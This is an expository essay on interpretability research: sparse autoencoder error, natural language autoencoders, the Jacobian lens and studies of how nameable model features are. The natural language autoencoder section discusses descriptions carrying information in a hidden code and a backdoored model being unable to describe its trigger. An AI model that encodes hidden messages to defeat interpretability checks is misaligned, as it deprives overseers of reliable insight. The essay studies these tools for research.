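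Networks can represent information in a very large number of ways, yet interpretability research keeps finding concepts that are already familiar to humans. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is vast and yet we have seen no sign of aliens. They argue that researchers have mostly used tools built to detect familiar concepts. They conclude that the literature is not "an unbiased census of model representations", and that unfamiliar concepts may seem absent because of where researchers have looked.

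This is a good reason to distrust the sample, but it isn't evidence that X contains anything, and the definition of X allows it to be empty. Pierucci and colleagues accept that models share many categories with people, as one would expect from systems trained mostly on human writing.

The boundary of H also depends on what counts as an available concept. If only concepts that somebody already has count, high-low frequency detectors were in X until Olah and colleagues worked out what they did, and then moved to H. If every concept that people could learn counts, those detectors were in H all along. The first reading fits the question of whether models share our concepts, while the second is closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's question of whether people can understand models at all.

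### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could give. Let Z be the set of all possible states at some point in a network, where a state is one complete list of activation values. They treat a property, meaning a yes-or-no distinction among states, as the set of states that have it. The states in which the model is representing Paris would form one such set, and an arbitrary collection of unrelated states would form another. The set of all properties is then the set of all subsets of Z, written P(Z).

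A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. We can number all such strings, for example by starting with the shortest, so we can also number the properties they describe.

No numbered list can contain every property if the set of states Z is infinite, as it is when activations can be any real numbers. Given any numbered list of properties, we can pick a different state for each number and define a new property that includes state 1 exactly when property 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when property 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list. This is the reasoning behind a theorem of Georg Cantor's. Since all finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, some properties have no finite description.

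Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. Listing a property's states would in principle describe it, but most of the lists would be far too long to use. Even a network of ten units that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 characters allows fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the properties can have a description that short.

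But a network can use very few of its possible properties. The ten-unit network might use only ten, one for each unit, and all ten might have ordinary names. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They reserve the word "representation" for internal structure that reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the model's computation, and they say that most properties do not qualify. They consider it an empirical question whether trained models have any representations outside H.

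The argument is even weaker than this concession suggests. People can write down any network with finitely many weights, each stored to finite precision. They can then describe any property it computes by giving the weights and the rule for reading the property off. So no such network computes any of the indescribable properties that Cantor's theorem guarantees. A description made of billions of weights would not give anybody a concept. But whether a shorter, more understandable description exists depends on what the network has learned, which cannot be determined by counting subsets. The same count applies to a thermometer whose readings can be any real number, and nobody would infer that thermometers have alien concepts.

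Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, whether or not people find those functions meaningful. These theorems leave the same gap, because they describe what networks could compute if someone chose the right weights.

### Biased sampling in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about V1, the area of the cortex that first processes signals from the eyes. In the standard account, many V1 neurons respond to edges or bars at a particular angle. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this account rested on a biased sample of neurons. The review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) includes a summary of their case.

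Most of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers moved a single microelectrode through the cortex until it picked up a neuron's signal. This method favours neurons that fire often. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that the average firing rate in primate cortex is low, yet many published recordings show rates well above one spike per second even without a stimulus. Olshausen and Field estimated that researchers may have missed as many as 60% of the neurons in V1.

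The lecture slides by Olshausen, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, give the arithmetic behind their best-known figure. Researchers miss 5–10% of neurons because the electrical signals are small, another 5–10% because the neurons seem not to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they fire too rarely. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen puts the share that researchers have sampled adequately at about 40%, which he calls generous. For the neurons in the sample, models explained 30–40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives

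0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

so about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained. This calculation counts every missed neuron as wholly unexplained. If the missed neurons behaved like the sampled ones, the same models would explain 30–40% of V1. Much of the 85% is therefore activity that nobody had checked, and it may or may not be different.

Olshausen and Field thought the biases extended to stimuli and theories. Researchers had mostly shown animals spots, bars and gratings, and the familiar division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells might be a product of those stimuli. Olshausen and Field also blamed an emphasis on "telling a story", which encourages researchers to show where a theory succeeds and not where it fails. Elsewhere in the review, David Tolhurst pointed out a definition that works like the ichthyologist's net. Under this definition, a cell counts as simple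 only if researchers can predict its responses from a map of the places where light and dark excite it. Taken literally, it would reclassify any simple cell with unpredictable responses as complex, so "we would be bound to understand simple cells".

Not all the reviewers were as pessimistic as Olshausen and Field, and later work supports parts of the standard account. In one study with single electrodes, about 75% of neurons in the upper layers of V1 were sharply tuned to orientation. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination in primates* reports that recordings from permanently implanted electrodes, which don't favour active neurons in the same way, gave a share consistent with this. *A parameter-free statistical test for neuronal responsiveness* describes a more sensitive test, which detected responses to moving gratings in more than 93% of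 V1 neurons. On these points, the biased sample seems to have been roughly accurate.

The nameable features in the literature could turn out to be typical. But neuroscientists had to sample differently to find out whether the neurons they had studied were typical. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* describes one such project, which recorded more than 63,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex because the field lacked large, unbiased surveys.

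### What random draws of latents can fix

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every activation in a network. They also have a good reply to the charge that they select features that are easy to name. SAE training uses no labels, and researchers can then draw latents at random, try to name each one and report every result, as some studies have done.

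This procedure removes most of the filters, because nobody chooses which concepts to look for, there is no fixed list of answers, and the latents people inspect are chosen at random. If the researchers also report their failures, they remove the publication filter, at least within that study. Pierucci and colleagues' criticism applies much less to such a study than to a collection of probes, and the study may be close to the top row of the table. Even if an SAE were twice as likely to recover a nameable feature as an unnameable one, each nameable latent would still favour "mostly nameable" by about 2 to 1.

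However, sampling latents at random doesn't remove bias from the choice of method. If researchers chose a type of SAE, or a number of active latents, because the results were easy to name, the latents they sample from have already been selected for being easy to name. The sparsity objective could also favour nameable features indirectly. People tend to have words for things that stand out because they are absent most of the time, such as Byzantium or legal citations. A property present to some degree in almost every sentence may be harder for people to name and harder for an SAE to isolate.

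The SAE's training text also affects which features are found. If the model uses a feature only in situations missing from that text, the feature will probably get no latent.

A random sample of latents is also not a random sample of the model's features, because an SAE can split one feature among several latents. Suppose a model has ten features, five of them nameable, and the SAE splits each nameable feature into four latents but gives each of the others only one. Then 20 of the 25 latents, or 80%, are nameable, although only half of the features are. If the SAE split the unnameable features this way instead, only 20% of the latents would be nameable.

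Finally, researchers can only sample the latents that an SAE has, so even a large, carefully labeled sample leaves out the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

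## Reconstruction error: what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE never rebuilds a model's activations exactly, and some researchers call the part it misses "dark matter". How far this weakens the first premise depends on the size and content of the missing part.

### Explained variance is not a count of concepts

An SAE can explain 90% of the variance in a layer's activations and still miss more than 10% of what the layer represents. Explained variance weights each feature by how much it makes the activations vary, and a rare feature makes them vary very little.

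A feature that has strength s when present, and is present on a fraction p of tokens, adds s²p(1 − p) to the variance. At strength 1, a feature present on half of all tokens adds 0.25, while a feature present on one token in 100,000 adds about 0.00001. If a model has ten of these common features and 25,000 of the rare ones, all independent, the common features add 2.5 in total and the rare ones add 0.25. An SAE that captured the ten common features perfectly and missed all 25,000 rare ones would explain 2.5/2.75, or about 91%, of the variance.

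The numbers are invented, but many nameable features are rare in real models too, so the unexplained 10% could contain most of a model's concepts or hardly any.

Researchers can also measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much worse the predictions become. When OpenAI's researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the increase is smaller than the 10% figure suggests, but it is still large for replacing a single layer. The increase also doesn't show how many concepts the SAE missed, because loss is an average over tokens, and a concept that matters on one token in 100,000 barely affects it.

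### Predicting the error

OpenAI's researchers also found that reconstruction error falls as SAEs get larger but levels off above zero. They suspected that part of each activation has a denser structure than an SAE can capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark investigated this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by checking whether the error is predictable. They tested 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations, fitting their predictions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

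Write e for the error x − x̂. Engels and colleagues first predicted its squared length from a weighted sum of the entries in x. This usually explained between 70% and 95% of the variation, and over 90% in many cases, though it worked less well in the first and last few layers. They then predicted the error vector itself with a linear map B:

e ≈ Bx

The linear prediction Bx explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in e, typically about half. The paper calls Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error.

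The small SAE from earlier shows how an error can be linearly predictable. It rebuilt the activation (5, 4, 1) as (5, 4, 0). If none of its latents contributes to the third number, the error in that position always equals the activation's third number, so a linear map that copies this number predicts the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues concluded that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. They also checked whether B was just undoing shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to come out too small. If it were, Bx would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

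In the middle layers, for SAEs with similar L0, the linear error shrank as the number of latents increased, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank a little. The larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error.

### Why the nonlinear error may hold fewer unlearned features

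Engels and colleagues explain these results by treating the error as a sum of three parts:

e = features not yet learned + dense content + error introduced by the SAE

Dense content is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. Unlearned features should be easy to predict linearly from the activation if their directions hardly overlap with those the SAE has learned. The SAE's own mistakes should be hard to predict this way, because ReLU makes its output a nonlinear function of the activation. Larger SAEs learn more features, so if only the linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as SAEs grow, that part probably contained the unlearned features.

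They tested this idea in three ways. The first test relies on the fact that the squared length of a sparse sum of features should be easy to predict from the activation. For example, suppose two features have directions at right angles and are each either off or on, with strengths 2 and 3 when on. The squared length of the activation is 4 if only the first is on, 9 if only the second is on, and 13 if both are. Adding twice the reading along the first direction to three times the reading along the second gives exactly these numbers. The squared length of the linear error was easy to predict in this way, but the squared length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict.

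For the second test, Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error from an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The linear-error SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear-error SAE. In an automated test, labels for the linear-error SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more accurate. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear error may still contain unlearned features, though fewer than the linear error.

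In the third test, they added each kind of error back to the reconstruction and measured how far the model's predictions recovered. Each kind improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions. But this doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains features, because adding it back would also improve the predictions if it consisted only of the SAE's own mistakes.

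The researchers also tested their method on artificial activations with a known answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as the true activations, hid some of its latents, and added noise in two places to imitate dense content and SAE mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method did not work as expected. They suggest that random directions lack structure that real features have, but the result makes the three-part account less certain.

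### What each part would mean for shared concepts

If the error is mostly ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned, larger SAEs should gradually find them. Anthropic's researchers found that how often a city, chemical element, animal or food occurs predicts whether an SAE learns a feature for it. The missing features would then tend to be for rare things, such as small towns. People could name many of these, but rare features might also include distinctions that only a model trained on a vast amount of text would draw. The features found so far would be some guide to the missing ones, but not a random sample of the model's features.

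Dense content could be evidence for or against the view that models share human concepts. It might be noise, a familiar concept stored in a form that a sparse autoencoder can't capture, or something people have no word for.

Error that the SAE itself introduces is not evidence about the model's concepts. If most of the error were of this kind, the latents would cover more of what the model represents than explained variance suggests. Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error, which larger SAEs can't remove, is mostly of this kind. If they are right, it is the least worrying part of the error for the argument from nameable features. A stronger encoder, which searched harder for the best combination of latents, reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A poor choice of latents is therefore unlikely to explain most of the nonlinear error, though the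 latents' directions could still be slightly wrong.

There is nothing here to show that models have concepts people lack.

### Features that are not single directions

An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up multiples of fixed directions, which works well for a feature that is usually absent and varies only in strength. But in earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Engels and colleagues also cite Róbert Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks on artificial tasks and found "onion-like" features that no small set of directions can capture.

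A simplified calculation shows how an SAE represents a circle. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51 degrees, moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. An SAE could cover the circle with four latents that point right, up, left and down. Most days would activate two of them, and the active values would add up to 1.27 on average. Or it could use seven latents, one for each day, with a single active value of 1. The sparsity penalty favours the seven latents because their active values have a smaller total.

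People would correctly label these latents "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and the SAE would reconstruct all seven points perfectly. But the labels don't show that the days form a circle or that the model can count forward by moving around it. In this case the labels leave out something the model shares with people, who also think of the week as a cycle.

The same seven latents could produce reconstruction error even when the model represents an ordinary concept. Monday's latent needs a threshold in its encoder to stay off on Tuesday. Suppose the model represented Monday night as the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. Both days' latents would switch on with a value of about 0.74, and their combined reconstruction would be a third too long. Researchers would measure this error as unexplained variance.

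A different architecture would miss different things, because each design relies on some assumption about the shape of a feature. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small channel for dense content alongside the sparse latents, which would capture some of what the method currently leaves out.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Reconstruction error also affects circuit tracing, in which researchers draw a graph of the features that led a model to a particular output, with arrows for their effects on one another. They use SAEs or transcoders, which are similar networks trained to imitate part of a model's computation. The active latents don't fully account for what the model does, so the researchers add error nodes for the difference.

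An error node can have a large effect on the output, but it has no label. The graphs that Anthropic's researchers published in 2025 also show only what error nodes influence, not what produced them. When the researchers ran a small 18-layer model on transcoder features alone, without the error nodes, it chose the same next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts.

Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the total SAE error at one layer from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model. The rest remains unexplained, so a graph in which every latent has a sensible name may still leave out part of the reason for the model's answer.

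### Passing activations through text

Anthropic researchers published two methods in 2026 that produce words directly instead of unnamed latents. These methods offer another way to study how much of an activation people can describe.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error further.

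Before the main training, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 short passages and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each passage stopped. They trained one copy, the verbalizer, to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the other, the reconstructor, to produce the activations from Claude's answers. At this stage, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) typically explains 30–40% of the variance. After the main training, the NLAs in the paper explained 60–80%.

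The 60–80% figure does not show that readable English can convey that share of what an activation represents. It measures explained variance, which gives little weight to rare features. The reconstructor is also a language model, so it can fill in things that the description leaves out. For example, if the description is of a French legal contract, the reconstructor can add whatever activations for such contracts usually have in common, including features that nobody could name.

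### Whether the text means what it says

The reconstruction objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the preparation stage, the text turned into gibberish while the explained variance rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information did not depend on the exact wording or order. It fell much more when they cut the descriptions to two or three sentences, as expected if the cuts removed real information.

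The researchers also edited a description to see if the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the method worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used.

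However, many statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gives accuracy rates for Anthropic's NLA on Opus 4.6. Statements about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named things and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were true.

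The Qwen test shows more directly that good reconstruction proves little about whether an NLA's statements are true. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and prepared another by training it on answers from Claude, which they had told to make every statement false. After this preparation, the second NLA explained 33% of the variance, against 61% for the ordinary one. By the end of training, the figures were 68% and 70%. Yet a Claude model that checked the second NLA's statements against the original texts judged 99.3% of them implausible. The ordinary NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its statements were judged plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

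The false descriptions may have worked because they contained a little accurate information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it made up everything else, and an NLA prepared only on the final paragraph of each answer, which covers that last word, reached 67%. The false statements may also have worked as a code. If the verbalizer always describes baking recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means baking. Paraphrasing or translating the description would not expose this, because the reference to dogs would remain.

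Qwen2.5-7B is small, and its NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA explained less of the variance, 61%, so explained variance is a poor guide to accuracy even between NLAs. An NLA description can suggest what a model represents, but researchers need other evidence, such as the rhyme experiment, to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say the method may be unable to put some of the information in activations into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

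### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens starts from the words a model might say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the model's final-layer activations, at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. They averaged the tables over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens computes

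scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts.

This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, with no negative weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

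The part of a representation inside the J-space is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in a different example before it answered. Swapping the inside part put the new example among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

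The J-space covers what the model is ready to output, and people can name many things outside it, so the 10% is not the share of a model's representations that people can name. After the researchers set aside latents that merely predict the next token, at most about 15% of SAE latents lay in the J-space. Many of the others dealt with grammar and bookkeeping. One, for example, represented the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, which is an unusual concept but has a clear label. Common concepts can also lie outside the J-space. When the model processed sentences in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly, but the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

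The lens is also biased toward familiar words, because it can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, calls the lens a useful approximation but predicts it will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. For example, a model that reads numbers one digit at a time has no token for twenty-two, but it probably has a direction for that number.

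Gurnee and colleagues also tried describing each activation with several short phrases instead of single tokens, using a method called the oracle lens. It has less freedom than an NLA to fill in missing information, because it must rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each phrase, and the part that turns phrases into directions stays fixed during the oracle's training. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that stops the most variable directions from dominating. Because of this rescaling, the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for the J-space or the 60–80% for NLAs.

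At some positions and layers, the highest-scoring tokens in the ordinary Jacobian lens made no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these readings are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise, and they have not measured how often such readings occur.

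## How many features people can and cannot name

The argument's second premise is that people can name most of the features researchers have found. Since 2023, researchers have tested this premise in several studies that sampled latents and reported both failures and successes. Their results vary widely, partly because they counted different things.

### Human ratings of a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a team member, Adam Jermyn, rate latents and neurons from a small language model without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one, then scored his confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, how well it matched the text that activated the unit, and how well it matched the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

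Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning if you look only at their strongest activations. The team therefore divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn separately scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. His interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

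This is good evidence for the premise, at least for one SAE on a one-layer model, as judged by one rater who had helped to build it. But Bricken and colleagues' sample excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, out of 4,096 in total. Their informal impression was that almost none of the very rare latents made sense, while almost all the others did, and they attributed the rare cluster to the way the SAE was trained.

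Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on a similar model, reached a different view of his own rare cluster. It contained more than half of his latents, though he used a higher cutoff for rarity, one token in 10,000. Nearly all the rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction appeared when he trained SAEs from different random starting points, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant.

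### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Of these latents, 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, were dead. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that these shares depend heavily on training technique.

Templeton and colleagues tested how well labels fitted by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare them with the text on which latents fired. Scores ranged from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identified it. They scored about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The labels fitted strong activations very well and weaker ones less well. For example, the bridge latent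 fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

The researchers had picked these four for their straightforward meanings and said the four were not representative. For a fairer test, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. On average, labels predicted the latents' activity much better than the neurons'. This shows that SAEs give people more nameable units than neurons do, but we can't tell from the averages how many latents have good names.

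In the best examples, the name fits well. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the bridge latent was the most active on average. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

Finding the correct name for a latent can take several tests. The researchers noticed another latent firing on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code, which on its own would suggest a typo detector. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on misspellings in English prose. They then found that it fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so they settled on the name "errors in code".

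Some concepts with obvious names also have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Combinations of latents may still identify the others. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Counting nameable latents can therefore miss nameable concepts in a model.

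### The odd-one-out test

A low rating can mean that a latent has no recognisable pattern, or that the rater recognised one but couldn't put it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a test that doesn't require describing the pattern. They showed a judge five short pieces of text and asked which was the odd one out. Four activated the same latent at a similar strength and had the active tokens highlighted. The fifth did not activate it and had random tokens highlighted. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

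Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 latents from four SAEs trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was over 80% for one third of the latents and under 30% for one in seven.

Some of these successes were lucky guesses. If a judge sees the pattern in a fraction q of tests and guesses in the rest, then

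accuracy = q + (1 − q)/5

On this simple model, an accuracy of 65% across all tests gives a q of about 56%, meaning the judges saw the pattern in about 56% of the tests. For tests that used the strongest activations, an accuracy of 78% gives a q of about 73%.

The judges saw only about 10 to 20 tests per latent, so individual scores are noisy. But noise can't explain most of the spread, so some latents really are much easier to recognise than others. If every latent had a true accuracy of 65%, only about 6% would score above 80% in 15 tests, and fewer than 1% would score below 30%. The overall shares are less certain because the sample had only 56 latents. An observed share of one in seven is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 26% of the latents in these SAEs.

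About 86% of the latents were at least somewhat recognisable, but only a third were highly recognisable. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on how recognisable a latent must be to count.

The test can also be easier than naming, because a judge can pass it without working out exactly what a latent responds to. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Suppose one of them responds to "the" in physics. A judge could easily tell four examples with "the" highlighted from a fifth with random words highlighted, without noticing that the four are about physics.

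This happened when Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the test to a language model, using latents from a network that predicts protein shapes. Of 141 latents sampled from those that fire fairly rarely, 17 (12%) reached 50% accuracy. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better overall than the language model, and 16 of the 17 latents also passed with it. The language model had mostly been recognising repeated amino acids rather than their role in the protein.

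### Good reconstruction with poor labels

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without producing latents that anyone can label. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on image models, one for each combination of three SAE designs, three models and three sets of pictures. The SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance. To score the labels, the researchers cut each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model caption every piece. A language model used some of the captions to label a latent, then used the label to predict the latent's activity on other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the SAEs.

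These scores are low, but they don't mean that most of the latents are unnameable, because people can evidently name a latent and still be poor at predicting exactly how active it will be. When the researchers asked 16 people to interpret two latents, most correctly identified "branches" and "water", yet the correlations for their own predictions averaged only 0.51 and 0.63.

The captions may also have left out relevant information. The captioning model had to describe textures, shapes and colours in one small piece of a picture, so its captions would leave out anything recognisable only from the whole scene. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the latents and how much to their procedure.

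Some of the SAEs were also barely sparse. In one design, about half of all latents were active at once, so there was little reason to expect each to have its own meaning. Even the sparsest design, with fewer than 1% active, never averaged above 0.43. The study is good evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to nameability, but much weaker evidence about how many features in image models people could name.

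### How the denominator changes the share

Even if two studies agree about every latent, they can report very different shares. Take an invented SAE with 10,000 latents:

- 3,900 are dead.
- 6,000 are rare, each firing on one token in 200. On average, 30 of them are active at a time.
- 100 are frequent, each firing on one token in five. On average, 20 of them are active at a time.

Suppose a rater finds labels that fit the strongest activations of 4,800 rare latents and 20 frequent ones, but these labels fit the whole range of activations for only 3,000 of the rare latents and 10 of the frequent ones.

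| What the label must fit | Share of all latents | Share of live latents | Share of live latents, weighted by how often they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 4,820 / 10,000 = 48% | 4,820 / 6,100 = 79% | (24 + 4) / 50 = 56% |
| Whole range | 3,010 / 10,000 = 30% | 3,010 / 6,100 = 49% | (15 + 2) / 50 = 34% |

The same SAE and the same rater's judgements support a headline of 79% or one of 30%.

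Most studies exclude dead latents, which is reasonable because these latents never respond to anything in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values score about as well as ordinary ones, also excluded latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Excluding latents that do fire, however rarely, is harder to justify. Leaving out the very rare cluster made little difference in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, where it was only 7% of the latents, but a similar decision would remove more than half of the latents in Nanda's.

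Templeton and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations on the grounds that they most influence the model's behaviour. But a label that fits only the strong activations describes only part of what a latent does. Paulo and Belrose had a language model try to pick out one weak activation of a latent from among four strong ones. It succeeded up to 51% of the time, so weak and strong activations of the same latent often look different.

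Weighting matters because frequent latents tend to be harder to label. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. They give the extreme example of an SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of neighbouring tokens, while a few others fire constantly and carry all the remaining information. Nearly every latent would have a perfect label, but the labels would leave out most of the information in the activations.

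The weighted share is the better measure of how much of the model's activity on an ordinary token people can describe. The unweighted share of live latents is closer to a count of concepts, although an SAE can split one concept among several latents. The unweighted share fits the second premise better because that premise is about most features.

### Four kinds of uninterpretable latent

When a rater can make no sense of a latent, there are at least four possible reasons:

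- The latent is an artefact of the SAE, and nothing in the model corresponds to it.
- The latent is a mixture of several concepts, which may all have ordinary names.
- The latent stands for a concept that a person could name with more work or more knowledge.
- The latent stands for a concept that people lack.

Bricken and colleagues thought their very rare latents were artefacts. Researchers long suspected the same of dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and are hard to interpret from the text alone. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on the small model Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few dense latents formed, whereas dense latents still formed when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents.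 Most dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

They may still be mixtures. Suppose a model always keeps track of two things, its position in the sentence, p, and how formal the text is, f. One SAE might learn latents for p and f. Another might learn p + f and p − f, from which it can reconstruct both quantities exactly:

p = ((p + f) + (p − f)) / 2 and f = ((p + f) − (p − f)) / 2

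A rater would see p + f activate strongly late in casual sentences and early in formal ones, and might well give up on naming it. Sparsity usually discourages such mixtures, but it does little when both quantities are almost always present. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may mix the model's real features in this way, and suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features.

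People have come to understand many latents with more work. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers then noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. When they decoded the other strings, they found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

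Sometimes a rater has to look at the model's output, rather than the text it is reading, to see what a latent means. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense latents that made no sense from the tokens on which they fired. Their combined activity closely followed how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing one of them changed that uncertainty. Other dense latents raised or lowered the chances of next tokens beginning with a particular letter.

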